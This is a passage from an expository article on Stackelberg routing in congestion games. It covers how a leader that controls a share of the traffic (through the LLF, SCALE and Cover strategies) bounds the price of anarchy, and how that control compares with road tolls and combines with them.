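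If all local drivers took their side roads, total latency would be $(1+\alpha)/2$, which is less than 1. But the highway section is faster than the side road as long as any of the group is missing from it, so every selfish local driver takes the highway. The leader can keep local drivers off only by routing them itself, and there are more of them than it controls. Each unit of local traffic that it sends down a side road removes $2k/(1+\alpha)$ from the highway's total delay, so a long-distance trip still takes at least

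$$k-\alpha\cdot\frac{2k}{1+\alpha}=k\,\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

Multiplying by the number of long-distance drivers and dividing by the total latency when all local drivers take the side roads gives a ratio of at least $k\bigl(\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\bigr)^2$. With a quarter of the traffic under control, this bound is 3.6 for ten sections and 36 for a hundred. A leader with 90% of the traffic does better, but the ratio is still at least 11 with 4,000 sections.

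The drivers in this example make different trips. To get the same result for a single origin and destination, Bonifaci and colleagues join all the starting points to a common origin and all the end points to a common destination. Some of the joining roads have latency functions so steep that they act as capacity limits and force the traffic to divide in nearly the right proportions.

The ratio can grow without limit only if the network also grows without limit. For a single commodity on a network with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, LLF guarantees a ratio of at most $(n-1)(m+1/\alpha)$. For the Braess network, with the leader controlling a quarter of the traffic, this bound is 27. That is a weak guarantee, but without a leader there would be none.

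The negative result also applies to altruism, because the leader's vehicles could equally be drivers who care only about the common good. Whatever routes these drivers choose, a fixed share of wholly selfish drivers can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Bonifaci and colleagues contrast this with a theorem of Chen and Kempe, in which every driver gives the same weight $\beta$ to the average delay and the rest to their own. If total latency is convex, the ratio is then at most $1/\beta$ on any network, so slight altruism from every driver can guarantee a bound that complete altruism from most drivers cannot.

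### Comparison with a larger demand

Bonifaci and colleagues also give a guarantee that holds on every network, but it is relative to the optimum for a larger demand. Let $\lambda=1+\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, and let $o$ be the optimal load when every commodity has $\lambda$ times as much traffic. If the leader routes $\alpha/\lambda$ times $o$, which uses exactly its share of the actual traffic, the total latency is at most that of $o$.

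The proof takes a few lines. Write $f$ for the combined load of leader and followers. The followers are on shortest paths, so rerouting them in the leader's proportions at the current delays would not save any time. Therefore

$$C(f)\le\frac1\lambda\sum_e o_e\,\ell_e(f_e).$$

On an edge where $f_e\ge o_e$, the term $o_e\ell_e(f_e)$ is at most $f_e\ell_e(f_e)$. On any other edge, the difference $o_e-f_e$ is at most $(1-\alpha/\lambda)\,o_e$, because the leader alone supplies $\alpha/\lambda$ of $o_e$, and the delay $\ell_e(f_e)$ is at most $\ell_e(o_e)$. Adding up the edges gives

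$$\lambda\,C(f)\le C(f)+\Bigl(1-\frac\alpha\lambda\Bigr)C(o).$$

For this value of $\lambda$, both $\lambda-1$ and $1-\alpha/\lambda$ equal $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, so $C(f)\le C(o)$.

Without a leader, $\lambda$ is 2, by an earlier theorem of Roughgarden and Tardos that the total latency of selfish routing is at most that of optimally routing twice the traffic. Controlling a quarter of the traffic lowers $\lambda$ only to $1.87$, and controlling three quarters lowers it to $1.5$.

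The result is more useful when stated in terms of capacity. On links with queueing delay $1/(c-x)$, multiplying every capacity $c$ by $\lambda$ and using SCALE gives a total latency no higher than perfect control would achieve with the original capacities. An internet provider that routes three quarters of the traffic in its network could therefore match the original optimum with 50% more capacity, while one that routes none of it would need to double its capacity.

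### Players who cannot divide their traffic

When each player must use a single path, the price of anarchy for linear delays is $2.5$ instead of $4/3$. Fotakis adapts both strategies to this case in *Stackelberg Strategies for Atomic Congestion Games*. LLF assigns the controlled players to the slowest routes in the optimum. SCALE cannot send a fraction of a player along a route, so it picks the controlled players at random and gives each one their optimal route. With a quarter of the players under control, LLF's worst-case ratio is between $2.06$ and $2.16$, and SCALE's is at most $2.125$ on average over the random choice. On parallel links, LLF keeps the guarantee of $1/\alpha$ for arbitrary latency functions.

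Fotakis proposes a third strategy, *Cover*, for games with many more players than resources. The leader puts at least $\lambda$ controlled players on every resource, or as many as the optimum has there if that is fewer, where $\lambda$ is a whole number unrelated to the demand factor above. With linear delays, the ratio is at most $(4\lambda-1)/(3\lambda-1)$. With 1,000 players and 50 resources, controlling 50 players is enough for $\lambda=1$, which guarantees a ratio of at most $1.5$. As $\lambda$ grows, the guarantee approaches $4/3$, the price of anarchy for negligible users. Bilò and Vinci (2015), in *On Stackelberg Strategy in Affine Congestion Games*, later determined the exact ratios for LLF and Cover and improved the bound for SCALE.

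### Control compared with tolls

LLF and SCALE require the same information about the network as fixed tolls that induce the optimum, because they start from the optimal loads. But the leader does not need to know how users value time, since followers respond only to delay. Swamy adds that control requires neither money nor communication with the selfish users.

The leader must know which drivers will obey. According to *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025), existing methods assume that the leader knows each driver's probability of complying and the routes they would otherwise prefer. Some models treat all autonomous cars as obedient and all human drivers as selfish. *TASR* (2024) criticizes this for excluding people who would accept a recommendation.

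SCALE requires the leader to control the same share of every commodity's traffic, whereas LLF, with several commodities, may require control of most of the drivers from one suburb and none from another. A leader that cannot choose which vehicles it controls may therefore be unable to use LLF.

Controlling traffic and charging tolls also differ in who bears the burden. When all traffic makes the same trip, Correa and Stier-Moses note that the followers' average delay is never higher than that of the leader's vehicles. In the Pigou network, if the leader controls a quarter of the traffic and uses LLF, its vehicles have a delay of 1 and the followers have a delay of $0.75$. A toll of $0.25$ on the fast road produces the same loads, but the whole saving of $0.1875$ goes to the authority instead of the followers.

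When each user controls a negligible share of the traffic, tolls can implement the optimum on any network with positive delays, while a leader who controls a fixed share of the traffic may end up arbitrarily far from it. Even on the highway with $k$ sections, a toll of 1 on each section makes it an equilibrium for all local drivers to take their side roads. But long-distance drivers then pay $k$ in tolls, as much as the delay they would face with neither tolls nor a leader. Lower tolls would draw local drivers back onto the highway.

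### Using control and tolls together

Controlling some of the traffic can reduce the tolls needed. Suppose the fast road in the Pigou network takes $x^{100}$. The optimum puts $95.5\%$ of the traffic on it, and the average trip takes $0.055$. To keep the remaining $4.5\%$ on the slow road, the authority must charge $0.99$ on the fast one, 18 times the average travel time. A leader who controls that $4.5\%$ can put it on the slow road without a toll.

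Swamy shows that a combination of this kind works on any network with a single commodity. The leader routes its share by LLF, and tolls then steer the followers so that the total load is optimal. No user pays more than $1/\alpha$ times the average travel time at the optimum, or four times that average if the leader controls a quarter of the traffic. This bound holds because tolls can implement the followers' part of the optimum without charging anyone more than the delay on the slowest path in that part, and LLF has already assigned the slower paths to the leader's traffic. Control alone may miss the optimum, and tolls without control can be arbitrarily large compared with travel times.

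The leader's share of the traffic may depend on tolls. *Pricing is All You Need to Improve Traffic Routing* (2025) models the rate at which drivers follow route advice as a random process that depends on congestion and tolls, and sets the tolls so that enough drivers comply.
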